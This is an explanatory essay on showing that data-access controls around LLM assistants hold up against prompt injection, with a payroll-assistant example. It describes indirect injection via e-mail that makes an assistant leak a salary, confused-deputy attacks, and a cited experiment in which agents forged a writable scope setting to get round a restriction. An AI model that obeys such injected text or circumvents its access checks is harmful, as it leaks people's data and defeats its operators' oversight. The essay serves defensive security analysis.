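# Showing that access controls around a language model hold under attack

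## Data-access boundaries, language models and the idea of assurance

A data-access boundary is a rule about which data may reach which person or program, together with the mechanism that enforces it. Examples include file permissions on a shared drive and the access rules of a payroll database. Until recently, the programs that requested data across such boundaries did only what their source code specified. Many applications now use a large language model to make these requests. A large language model is a program, trained on huge amounts of text, that produces the next piece of text from the text before it. The model reads a question in ordinary language, chooses which records or documents to fetch, and writes an answer. Developers often let it call other functions, known as tools, to send messages or change files. A model that works through a task by calling tools in a loop is called an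 agent.

A language model's behaviour depends on the text it reads, and outsiders can write some of that text. An organisation whose staff access payroll data through a model therefore needs good reason to believe that the data reaches only the people entitled to it, even when someone is trying to send it elsewhere. This is called assurance, meaning justified confidence that a stated security claim holds, based on evidence that others can examine.

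### The personnel assistant

Suppose a company runs a personnel assistant that answers staff questions from pay records and shared documents. It also reads incoming e-mail and can send e-mail. Employees may see their own pay record, and managers may see those of the people who report to them. Whatever the assistant fetches goes into the language model's context, which is all the text the model has available when it produces its next output. This text consists of the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question, the records and messages, and the model's own earlier output.

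The company wants to make two claims. The access claim is that a record enters the model's context only if the user being served is allowed to read it. The flow claim is that nothing in the model's context reaches anyone not entitled to it.

An employee asks an assistant what a colleague earns and says she is standing in for their manager this week. If the access claim holds, her story makes no difference, because the colleague's record never enters the model's context and the model cannot disclose it. If the assistant fetches the record, the access claim has failed even if the model declines to share it, because only the model's refusal then keeps her from learning the salary.

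Now the same employee asks about her own payslip and then has the assistant summarise her e-mail. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to send the user's salary to an outside address, and the assistant does so. She was entitled to see every record the assistant read, so the access claim held, but the flow claim failed. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes a similar attack in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in which a model inside an e-mail client forwards messages to an inbox that the attacker controls.

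The access claim is useful even though the flow claim covers whatever finally gets out, mostly because it is easier to establish. A program can use the sign-in and a permission table to work out whether a user may read a record before the model runs. Enforcing the access claim also limits what any later leak can contain.

The flow claim needs a harder judgement. An e-mail giving the employee's salary to her mortgage lender is legitimate if she asked the assistant to send it, but a leak if the assistant sent it because a hostile message asked for it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole account on the observation that the same action can be proper or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it and what the user wanted done. So the company has to decide who counts as an entitled recipient, and whether a user can make somebody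 one by asking.

### Prompt injection

Both scenarios depend on text that changes what the model does. Prompt injection is text written by an attacker that a model follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C dates the term to 2022. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of application risks, counts any content that the model parses, even if people cannot read it.

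Direct injection comes from the person typing, such as the employee with the invented stand-in role. Indirect injection arrives in content that the model reads, such as the stranger's e-mail, and its author may have no account on the system. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) presented indirect injection as a new route of attack and demonstrated it on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, and on applications built for the purpose. NIST distinguishes the two by whether the attacker is the system's primary user (direct) or a third party (indirect), and adds that in indirect attacks the primary user is often the one harmed.

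Siu and colleagues find definitions of this sort too coarse. A manager's e-mail asking the assistant to circulate the holiday rota is also an instruction in data, and a filter that treats every such instruction as an attack will block ordinary work. Under their definition, an indirect injection occurs when the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. This is probably closer to what a company cares about, but it is harder to check because someone must establish which piece of text caused the action. Siu and colleagues concede that there may be no perfect way to do this.

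### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, which translates source code for the machine, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, and the billing information was lost. The write succeeded even though the user had no permission to write in that directory, because the compiler had no way to specify whether a given write used the user's authority or its own.

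A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges for them. The personnel assistant can easily become one. In *Your RAG Pipeline Is a Data Access Layer*, Carlay describes a flaw he repeatedly finds in his reviews of public-sector systems, which he calls collapsed identity. Users sign in to the AI application under their own names, but the application connects to the database through a single service account with broad read access, so the database cannot distinguish a warehouse worker from the head of personnel. This is one practitioner's experience, not a survey, but the design is plausibly common because it is the quickest way to get a prototype working.

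Separate accounts do not remove the problem. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, study services that hold data for many client organisations, or tenants. The usual design lets the caller name a tenant t, and the service checks that t belongs to E(p), the set that the caller p may read. That check is sound as long as the caller's program text determines t. When a model supplies t, text in the context can determine it, and a single successful injection puts everything in the caller's entitlement within reach:

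Reachable(p) = the union of Rows(t) over all t in E(p)

If p is a manager with nine reports, E(p) holds ten pay records. Even if she asked about only one of them, a hostile e-mail can make the assistant fetch all ten without violating the access claim. In experiments by Baig and colleagues, models given a plausible pretext requested out-of-scope data in 26 of 41 trials, and a correctly working check allowed access in all 26 because the credential covered the data.

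*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the path such a request can take. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message asks for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can authenticate the caller but cannot detect that a stranger's e-mail caused the call.

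Hardy's remedy was the capability, an object that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The compiler would write its debugging output using a capability supplied by the user. Baig and colleagues doubt that this kind of remedy works for language models, because it relies on a deputy that can tell instructions from data, and a model receives both in one stream. David C makes a similar point when he calls models "inherently confusable". Still, the design in *The Stochastic Deputy* keeps part of Hardy's idea by deriving the scope of every read from the user's verified credential instead of letting the model name the tenant.

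### Where a control can sit

The company can place a control in the model or in the enforcement layer, which is ordinary code outside the model that permits or denies each read, tool call and outgoing message. Controls in the model include a system prompt that forbids disclosing other people's pay, training to prioritize the developer's instructions, and filters that are themselves models. *Tether* (2026) reports that many production agents use such a filter, a second model that reviews each proposed command before it runs.

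If the pay-record tool takes an employee number as an argument, the company may be relying on the model to supply the right number. If the tool instead takes no such argument and looks up whoever has signed in, no call can return a colleague's record, whatever an employee persuades the model of. A version for managers can let a manager choose among the employees who report to her, with the server checking her choice against the list.

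David C accepts that marking external text as data, or wrapping it in tags, makes injection harder, and Baig and colleagues call detection valuable, but they all question how far such measures can be relied on. If a filter misses a small share of attacks, the expected number of disclosures is that share times the number of attempts, and an attacker can keep rewording the attack. NIST suggests designing systems on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious actors will produce malicious output, and that a model with access to sensitive data may leak it.

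Moving everything into ordinary code also has drawbacks. David C relays a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. If the company applied this rule strictly, the personnel assistant would lose payroll access and the ability to send mail as soon as it opened a message from outside. This would prevent the salary e-mail, but also much of the work the company bought the assistant to do.

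### What a reference monitor demands

Putting a check in ordinary code is not enough if something can bypass or rewrite it. The standard for judging such a check comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different clearances to share one computer. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to reach data or a program against the user's permissions. The monitor must always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for analysts to show that it is correct.

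The check must be **always invoked**, meaning that every path by which data enters the context or leaves the system passes through it. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor that acts as the only proxy between model and tools and checks each call against its policies before the call reaches the tool. This works as long as the proxy is the only path. *Kairos* (2026) argues that monitors at this point cover only the actions an agent declares. If the personnel assistant has a tool that runs scripts, one declared call to "run this script" could open a network connection that no rule examined. *Kairos* therefore puts its monitor on the host machine, where all input and output must pass, and *Tether* traces the system calls and network requests that a command actually makes. An assistant with a few narrow tools may not need this lower-level monitoring, but it does once someone adds a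 general-purpose tool.

The monitor must be **tamper-proof**, meaning that the model's output cannot change the rules, the permission table or the record of who has signed in. Running the monitor as a separate process helps, as *Causality Laundering* notes of its own design, but the data the monitor relies on needs the same protection. After Baig and colleagues removed the tenant argument from the tools in their experiment, agents in 12 of 56 trials got round the restriction by forging the scope setting, which they could write to.

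An access control must be small enough to verify, and Anderson thought operating systems of 100,000 instructions or more practically impossible to validate. A language model consists of billions of learned numbers and has no source text to read, so a model acting as judge cannot meet this requirement, however well it scores. A policy checker can be short enough to verify. *Agenra* (2026) uses a core written in Lean, a language in which programs can carry machine-checked proofs, but users still have to trust its compiler and runtime.

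Meeting all three requirements shows that the rules are enforced, but not that they are the right rules. In *Agenra*'s example, a compromised directory returns a wrong address, and the message goes to the wrong person even though the monitor correctly follows its lookup rule. A monitor also cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote down. *Kairos* adds that permission to send a message can depend on where the content came from and what the user intended, which a monitor can at best approximate. A monitor that can only allow or refuse will sometimes block the mortgage e-mail or release the stolen one.

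### Claim, argument and evidence

Safety and security engineers set out an assurance case as a claim, an argument for it and the supporting evidence. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes a common notation for these cases, Goal Structuring Notation. It is a tree with claims at the top, the argument's strategy below them and references to evidence at the bottom. Assumptions, which the case accepts without support, have their own boxes, and a hollow diamond marks any branch that still lacks support.

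For the access claim, the company might divide its argument by path into the context, covering the pay-record tool, document search, the e-mail reader and any memory kept from earlier sessions. Evidence for the pay-record branch could be tests that call the tool as an employee, as a manager and as someone who has just changed jobs. The company would assume that sign-in identifies people correctly and that the list of who manages whom is up to date. If nobody has examined the memory branch, it is marked with the diamond. That gap would not be visible in a folder of passed tests with no argument connecting them.

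Baig and colleagues present a real but modest assurance case. They claim that for every user and every sequence of tool calls, including sequences an attacker chooses, the rows returned lie within the user's entitlement. The argument relies on five design properties and four stated assumptions. Their evidence is a code analysis showing that every tool reaches the database through one guarded path, and an end-to-end test on a live entitlement. They say that they have no machine-checked proof. Their claim covers only access, so a system could satisfy it and still send a user's own salary to a stranger.

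### What a complete claim has to name

The claim "the assistant is secure" is too vague to test. Anderson already wanted a formal statement of how people would use a system, in what environment, against what threat and with what authorisations, because different answers lead to different designs. A security claim about an assistant built on a language model needs to specify four things.

An assurance claim first has to identify the data it covers, including any copies. Search systems often store documents as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and Carlay warns that these can reveal relationships and the presence of a document even when nobody can read them directly. If the payroll system has strict permissions but the search index built from it has none, a claim about "pay records" that covers only the payroll system misses the unprotected index.

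An assurance claim must also specify the attacker's knowledge and access. NIST distinguishes, among other powers, the ability to query the model, to alter documents it will read and to change the model itself. The attacker's knowledge can range from nothing to the full weights. Baig and colleagues give their attacker a valid low-privilege account and complete control over which tools the agent calls and with what arguments. They rule out forged signatures, stolen database credentials and changes to the server. Granting the attacker this much control is useful in practice because the claim then doesn't depend on how well the current model resists persuasion.

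The claim must also list the channels that the attacker can observe. Some are obvious, such as the on-screen reply and outgoing e-mail. *Silent Egress* (2026) examines a less obvious one, in which content on a web page leads the agent to send out private data through its network requests. Image links can serve the same purpose. An attacker may also learn something from refusals, which the subtitle of *Causality Laundering* calls "denial-feedback leakage".

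The version of the system matters because a true claim can become false even if nobody changes the part it describes. Hardy explains, for example, that the compiler code that wrote the debugging file was correct when it was written, but became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler its licence. NIST likewise warns that an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment, and that new attacks or changes to the model can alter the result. Configuration matters too. *The Stochastic Deputy* describes two places to enforce its filter. In the first, a query that bypasses the filter fails with an error, while in the second it returns every tenant's data. The deployment measured in the paper used the second, weaker mode.

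A complete access claim for the personnel assistant might be that, in release 4.2 with the model, tools and permission tables listed in its configuration file, no pay record, and no index entry or summary derived from one, enters the context unless the signed-in user may read it. The claim would cover an attacker who has an ordinary staff account, knows the source code and system prompt, can e-mail any employee and dictates every tool call, but who cannot alter the server or steal another person's sign-in. The matching flow claim would add that nothing in the context reaches an unentitled person through replies, e-mail, fetched web addresses or loaded images. It would have to explicitly exclude response times and error messages.

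## Why the model itself resists formal guarantees

An access claim that assumes the attacker dictates every tool call does not rely on the model behaving well. The company might prefer a claim about the model itself, such as that it never acts on an instruction in a stranger's e-mail. If someone could prove that, much of the enforcement layer would be unnecessary. The way models take in text and the lack of an exact definition of an injected instruction are both serious obstacles to such a proof. The impossibility theorems that people cite are valid but a weaker obstacle, because they establish less about a personnel assistant than their titles suggest.

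### One stream of text

Web developers have already solved a problem that looks similar. Suppose a payroll page asks for a surname, and the program pastes whatever the user types into a command in SQL, the usual language for querying databases. A user who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command and read the whole table. This is SQL injection, and the standard remedy is a parameterised query. The developer writes the command with a placeholder for the surname. The database parses that command and settles which table to read and which column to compare before it puts the typed text in the placeholder. It then compares the text with the surnames on file, so a fragment of SQL is treated as a surname and cannot change the command.

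The personnel assistant handles an e-mail differently. The application joins the system prompt, the user's question and the e-mail into one sequence and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, computes from all of them which token is likely to come next, adds a token to the sequence and repeats. It never parses the developer's instructions and closes them to further change. David C writes that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and he considers comparing the two dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query.

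Markers around untrusted text make injection harder. But *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model still processes trusted and untrusted text as one sequence, so untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, measured how well models keep the two apart. They treat a model g as a function of an instruction s and some data d. They then add a short extra task x, the probe, to one or the other and compare the results:

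sep(g) = average over (s, d, x) of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

D measures how much two distributions of outputs differ. A model that only joins its two inputs behaves the same way in both cases, so it scores zero.

Nobody can compute this over all possible outputs, so Zverev and colleagues built a test set of 9,160 items in which each probe has a one-word answer that is unlikely to appear otherwise. In one item, the model judges the sentiment of a sentence about a product launch, and the data also contains a request for the name of a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model carried out the request. The practical separation score is based only on the probes that a model answers when they are given as instructions, and is the share of those that it leaves unanswered when they appear in the data. Utility is the share of all probes that the model answers when they are given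 as instructions.

| Separation / utility (%) | No mitigation | Best prompt found | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 / 83.3 | 95.3 / 96.6 | not tested |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 / 36.7 | 92.4 / 15.3 | 95.0 / 30.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 / 84.8 | 30.8 / 86.2 | 97.0 / 69.2 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 / 86.0 | 49.8 / 74.0 | 98.4 / 51.6 |
| Average of the seven open models | 37.5 / 67.8 | 52.6 / 62.3 | 95.5 / 50.0 |

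Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, raised separation to about 95% but cut the open models' utility by roughly a quarter. GPT-4 with a good prompt did well on both measures, but it had helped write the test set and still carried out hundreds of probes that it had been told only to process. The first column probably makes the models look worse than they are, because the data went into the user's message and developers train models to respond to users. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current products.

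For assurance, a bigger limitation is that the score averages results from harmless probes that nobody had optimised. An attacker can choose which e-mail to send and needs only one that works. A score of 99% would suggest that the company's everyday error rate is low, but it would not show that the model never fails.

### Nothing exact to prove

A proof needs an exact statement of what it proves. For the parameterised query, that statement is that the typed text cannot change the parsed command. SQL's grammar defines what a command is, but English has no grammar that identifies the instructions a model should ignore.

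Zverev and colleagues propose a clear rule that the model must execute its primary instruction and treat everything else as passive data. But Siu and colleagues point out that ordinary e-mails contain legitimate instructions. Wang and colleagues call jobs that rely on such instructions context-dependent tasks, such as booking whatever leave a manager's team has requested by e-mail. They found that existing benchmarks mostly leave these tasks out, which lets a defence score well by suppressing what the agent reads. They tested eight defences with such tasks included, and none combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay.

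The rule therefore needs exceptions that depend on facts outside the text, such as who wrote it. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) includes a type of injection that changes only a detail of the agent's planned actions, such as a recipient or an amount. "Please send my payslip to my new address" could be an attack of this type or a routine update from an employee.

A successful attack can be defined formally if someone specifies which outcomes count as violations. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) gives each attack its own set of violation conditions, and the attack succeeds when the outcome meets them. This works for a benchmark because its designers know what each planted instruction is meant to achieve. A proof about the model would also have to cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

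*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) proposes a different kind of definition, called semantic-faithful control. If two untrusted texts mean the same thing, the model must make the same decisions about refusing, calling tools and writing to memory. This requires a rule for when two texts mean the same thing. The paper's cautious version treats texts as equivalent only if they differ by changes of encoding, such as look-alike characters or added strings with no meaning. That rule is fairly precise, but it doesn't cover the company's main worry. An e-mail that openly asks for the user's salary differs in meaning from one that does not, so a model could obey every such request and still satisfy the definition.

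Exact statements are much easier to write about the software around the model than about the model itself. For example, "The pay-record tool returns only rows that the signed-in user may read" involves no judgement about language, and researchers can prove such statements even if they assume the model is hostile.

### What a certificate covers

Some defences do come with a proof, usually called a certificate. One of the clearest examples is erase-and-check, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023). It is meant to stop a user from getting a harmful request, such as one for bomb-making instructions, past a safety filter by adding a string of gibberish.

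The procedure runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit d. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure rejects the prompt. Suppose d is 20 and the attacker has added 15 tokens to a harmful request P. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, so if the filter catches P alone, the procedure catches the disguised version too. On average over a set of harmful prompts:

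detection rate of erase-and-check on P + α ≥ detection rate of the filter on P, for every addition α of at most d tokens

The proof removes the need to try every addition. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 additions of 20 tokens, but the procedure runs the filter only 21 times. When Kumar and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 as the filter, it caught 92% of 520 harmful prompts, so the certified rate is 92%. A small classifier trained for the job caught all 120 of its test prompts. A filter that rejected everything would also be certified at 100%, so Kumar and colleagues tested harmless prompts too. With Llama 2 and a limit of 20 tokens, the procedure passed 97% of them.

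Checking a prompt takes far more computation if the attacker can put the extra tokens anywhere. The number of versions to check grows with the length of the prompt times d if the tokens form one continuous block, but with the length to the power d if they are scattered. Even with the small classifier, allowing for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.01 seconds for a single check. A 500-token e-mail has about 21 trillion possible sets of six tokens to erase.

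The attacker in the personnel example does not have to stay within these limits, because they write the whole e-mail and can make it far longer than 20 tokens. More importantly, the certificate applies only when the additions hide a recognisably harmful request. A request to send a payslip to some address is not harmful as a piece of text, and employees make such requests all the time. Erasing tokens will not uncover anything for the filter to flag. The certificate also covers only additions to a request, not rewordings of it.

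SmoothLLM, another defence, makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the results. The certificate in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes that an adversarial suffix stops working once at least k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this to stopping with high probability, but it estimates the probability from a curve fitted to measured attack success rates. Either assumption is plausible for gibberish found by a search algorithm, but a polite request in English keeps its meaning when a few letters are wrong.

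Certificates now extend to agents' tool calls, but those in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) protect against tampering with the training data. They don't cover a hostile e-mail that arrives after training.

### Impossibility theorems

Other researchers have tried to prove that whole classes of defence must fail. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a trained model's output distribution P as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

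P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Training can make α, the weight of the bad part, very small. The theorem assumes that α is above zero, that a scoring function rates every sentence from −1 (bad) to +1 (good), and that the bad part's average score stays at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the two parts remain distinguishable, which means that each further sentence typical of the bad part favours it over the good part by at least β on average, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. Then for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

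(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The prompt consists of sentences that the bad part would be likely to produce. Each one is evidence that the text comes from that part, so the model's predictions shift towards it. In experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If log(1/α) is 18, β is 5 and ε is 0.01, about five sentences are enough. If the bad behaviour were a thousand times rarer, the prompt would need fewer than two more sentences. Wolf and colleagues also built such prompts for a chat version of Llama 2, and its behaviour turned bad after about three sentences.

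The theorem's assumptions may not hold for real models. Nobody can extract the two parts from a model, so Wolf and colleagues used a separately fine-tuned model in place of the bad one. A model may not split into parts that stay distinguishable as a conversation goes on. The scoring function fits a data boundary even less well. "Your colleague earns £41,000" is a proper answer to her manager and a leak to anyone else, so no fixed score for the sentence can be right in both cases. The theorem is better evidence about whether an attacker can coax a model into an objectionable persona than about whether the model will send records to the wrong person. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that making a behaviour rare in ordinary use makes it hard for an attacker to trigger.

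*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that check prompts before the model runs. It proves that if time-lock puzzles exist, no such filter that is significantly faster than the model can protect every possible model. Time-lock puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in one of these puzzles. The model has enough computing time to solve it and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter does not, and cannot tell the puzzle from an innocent prompt.

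Ball and colleagues prove only that there are models no fast filter can protect, and they concede that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. The company's model may not solve puzzles of this kind. They reply that artificial-looking flaws in cryptography have often turned into real attacks, which is a fair warning but doesn't prove anything about a particular product. Their theorem about output filters concerns outputs whose harm is difficult to judge, and they note that a filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to judge. It is easy to judge whether an e-mail's recipient is on an approved list, so the theorem doesn't rule out a filter that checks this.

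Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model receives them. They prove that it cannot have all of the following properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It makes every prompt strictly safe.

If the space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece, a continuous wrapper that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must also leave unchanged at least one prompt exactly on the threshold between safe and unsafe. This is because the set of prompts the wrapper leaves unchanged includes all its boundary points, while the set of safe prompts is missing at least one of its own.

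Bhatt and colleagues need further conditions to show that clearly unsafe prompts get through, because a prompt exactly on the threshold is not yet a leak. Their connected space of prompts is also an idealisation, since text is made of separate symbols. They offer a version for finite sets, in which a wrapper that makes everything safe must turn some different prompts into the same one, but a company would readily accept that. They checked the proofs by machine in Lean, which is good reason to trust the deductions but doesn't show that the premises describe a real assistant. The result does not cover filters that reject a prompt, output checks, further training or changes to the model's architecture.

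Pant and colleagues aim at the architecture itself. Suppose that someone tries to tell from a model's internal numbers whether a piece of text came from a trusted source, and that both kinds are equally common. The lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the numbers for trusted and untrusted text never overlap and 0 if their distributions are identical. At the input they must overlap, because the word "send" has the same embedding in a system prompt as in an e-mail. In later layers the surrounding text has altered the numbers, and there Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of deriving it. Whether training can remove most of that overlap is the main point in dispute. Their last step, that finite training cannot certify good behaviour over infinitely many encodings, is a good argument against claiming a guarantee, but it does not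 show that any given model will fail. They also exclude systems in which a policy engine outside the model decides on tool calls.

### Randomness is a separate problem

The calculation at the centre of a language model need not be random, although people sometimes blame these difficulties on randomness. Ball and colleagues define a language model as a deterministic algorithm that gives a probability for each possible next token, and a random draw then picks one. If the application instead always takes the most likely token, and the hardware and software compute everything in the same way, the same input always gives the same answer.

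The company would then know exactly what the assistant does with each e-mail it has tested. It would know very little about an e-mail with one word changed, and the 10^90 possible 20-token additions would still be too many to test. Wolf and colleagues note that their theorem also applies when the model always picks the most likely token, because the hostile prompt shifts the whole distribution.

Ordinary programs also have far too many inputs to test, but a reviewer can cover them all at once by reading the code. In the pay-record tool, for example, the reviewer can see that every path looks up the signed-in user. A language model has no such code to read. Unpredictable behavior doesn't by itself prevent a proof. If a program picks at random among the records a user may read, it is easy to prove that it never returns a forbidden one.

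Randomness makes tests harder to repeat. With sampling, the same attack text may fail in one run and succeed in the next. Batching can have a similar effect even without sampling. A server that handles several requests together may add numbers in a different order depending on the number of requests, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. A provider may also replace the model behind an unchanged product name, so that a repeated test runs on a different model without the tester knowing.

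These problems have practical remedies, including fixed model versions, careful records and repeated trials. To account for randomness when measuring Llama 2 as a filter, Kumar and colleagues drew 60,000 samples, enough to estimate its detection rate to within one percentage point at 99.9% confidence. That many trials can measure a random model accurately on a known set of prompts, but they don't show how it would respond to a message outside that set.

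### Models built to keep instructions apart

The best reply to the pessimists is that putting the prompt and the data in a single stream is a design choice. *StruQ* (2024) puts them in separate channels and trains the model to follow only the prompt. It reports that the trained models resist a wide range of attacks written by people, including adaptive ones, with little loss of utility. It claims only improved resistance to attacks found by automated optimisation. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) objects that the method requires changing the interface and retraining the model. A company that rents a closed model through a provider's interface may be unable to do either.

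*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model's architecture to rotate the embedding of each data token by a fixed 90 degrees, taking the numbers in the embedding two at a time. The word "send" in an e-mail therefore starts out as a different set of numbers from "send" in the system prompt. The application decides which text counts as data, so an attacker cannot change the label by typing a fake marker. After ordinary fine-tuning, with no attacks among the training examples, scores for separating instructions from data were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than for the same models with a conventional design.

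The design also reduced successful injections. On a benchmark of instructions planted in text, the average attack success rate across the models fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another, whose attacks differed more from the training data, it fell only from 45% to 36%. The conventional models in the comparison already had markers and a prompt explaining which part was data, so the design improved on those measures. But the tests used static benchmarks and single exchanges on fairly small models. Attacks designed against particular trained defences have since broken several of them.

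*ASIDE* undercuts part of Pant and colleagues' argument, because trusted and untrusted copies of a word no longer share an embedding. But the model still mixes the two kinds of text in its later layers, and nothing forces it to use the label correctly. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still lists typed regions of context and attention that accounts for a text's origin as research directions, and describes the challenge as ensuring that such labels have a real effect.

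A stricter design could prevent untrusted text from influencing any part of the computation that determines tool calls. Pant and colleagues exclude such models from their theorem, and in principle the design would support a guarantee. But it would rule out the context-dependent tasks that Wang and colleagues describe. An assistant built this way could summarise a team's leave requests for their manager, but the manager would have to book each one herself.

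## Proofs about the software around the model

Researchers can assume that the model may produce any output, including whatever an attacker would choose, and prove that the enforcement layer still limits where data can go. The security guarantee then does not depend on how the model responds to a hostile e-mail. The pay-record tool that looks up only the signed-in user is a small example.

Baig and colleagues argue this way for the access claim, which concerns one decision at a time. The flow claim is harder to prove because it covers everything that happens to a record after access is granted. The model might paraphrase a salary, add it to a web address or use it to choose which of two messages to send. A proof therefore needs a definition of a leak that covers whole runs of the system.

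### Noninterference and its exceptions

The classic definition, from 1982, is noninterference, the property that what an observer sees does not depend on the secrets. Let s be the secrets, such as pay records, let m be the messages an attacker sends, and let Obs(s, m) be everything the attacker can observe during the run. Noninterference requires that

Obs(s₁, m) = Obs(s₂, m) for all secrets s₁ and s₂ and all messages m

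Suppose the personnel assistant runs twice on the same e-mails, once with a salary of £41,000 in the records and once with £52,000. The property fails if any difference between the runs reaches the attacker, such as a changed word, an extra message or a request to a different web address. The definition does not mention instructions, so it does not depend on defining exactly what an injected instruction is.

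Useful assistants violate noninterference. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes a calendar assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's availability, whoever sends them. An attacker can send an ordinary request and get a reply that depends on the calendar, so the assistant fails the requirement even though it is doing its job.

The usual repair is declassification, which adds a policy naming what the system may release. If D(s) is the part of the secrets that the policy releases, the requirement weakens to

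if D(s₁) = D(s₂), then Obs(s₁, m) = Obs(s₂, m)

If D(s) is the user's free hours, the meeting reply passes, but a reply that also contains a password reset code fails. Other tasks need other policies, since sending a payslip to a lender releases a salary, while confirming someone's employment to a landlord should release only dates. Dongol objects that somebody has to write a policy for each task, and that such a policy describes what the agent may release, not what an injection adds. A company could write one broad policy for all tasks, but it would have to allow the release of salaries because some tasks send them.

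### Two models with separate duties

The design that Simon Willison named the dual-LLM pattern limits injections by splitting the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools and can only return values. Ordinary code keeps those values in variables, which the privileged model refers to by name without seeing their contents.

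Suppose an employee asks for a summary of today's e-mail. The privileged model issues commands to fetch the messages, have the quarantined model summarise them and display the result. If one of the messages contains a stranger's instruction to send her salary, only the quarantined model receives it, and that model cannot send anything.

The quarantined model can still return a corrupted value. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that if the model drafts a reply to a hostile e-mail, the draft may contain encoded private data or new injections aimed at the user's colleagues. Dongol proves a leak of this kind for an agent whose plan gives the quarantined model both the user's private notes and the attacker's e-mail, asks it for a reply and sends that reply. The injection makes the model quote the notes in its reply, which the agent then sends as planned.

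### CaMeL, traced through one request

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which also controls where values may go. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter tags every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the tags against a policy before each tool call.

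Suppose the employee types, "Send my latest payslip to the mortgage adviser who wrote to me this morning." The privileged model reads that sentence and the list of tools, and might write this:

```
message = find_email(topic="mortgage", date="today")
address = ask_quarantined(message, "adviser's address", type=Email)
payslip = get_my_payslip()
send_email(to=address, attachment=payslip)
```

At the first line, the interpreter tags the message as coming from outside, with the employee and the adviser as its readers. At the second, the quarantined model reads the message and must return text in the form of an e-mail address. This text inherits the message's tags. The payslip gets a tag that lists the employee as its only reader. At the last line, the interpreter finds that the recipient is not allowed to read the payslip. Depending on the company's policy, it refuses the call or asks the employee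 to confirm it.

Suppose the message also contains an instruction to send the pay records of her whole team. The program was complete before any model read the e-mail, so it has no line that could do this. The injection can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of the adviser's. The interpreter stops that call because the attacker is not a permitted reader either. However, the employee sees a request for confirmation whether the address is the adviser's or the attacker's, and she can tell which it is only by checking it herself.

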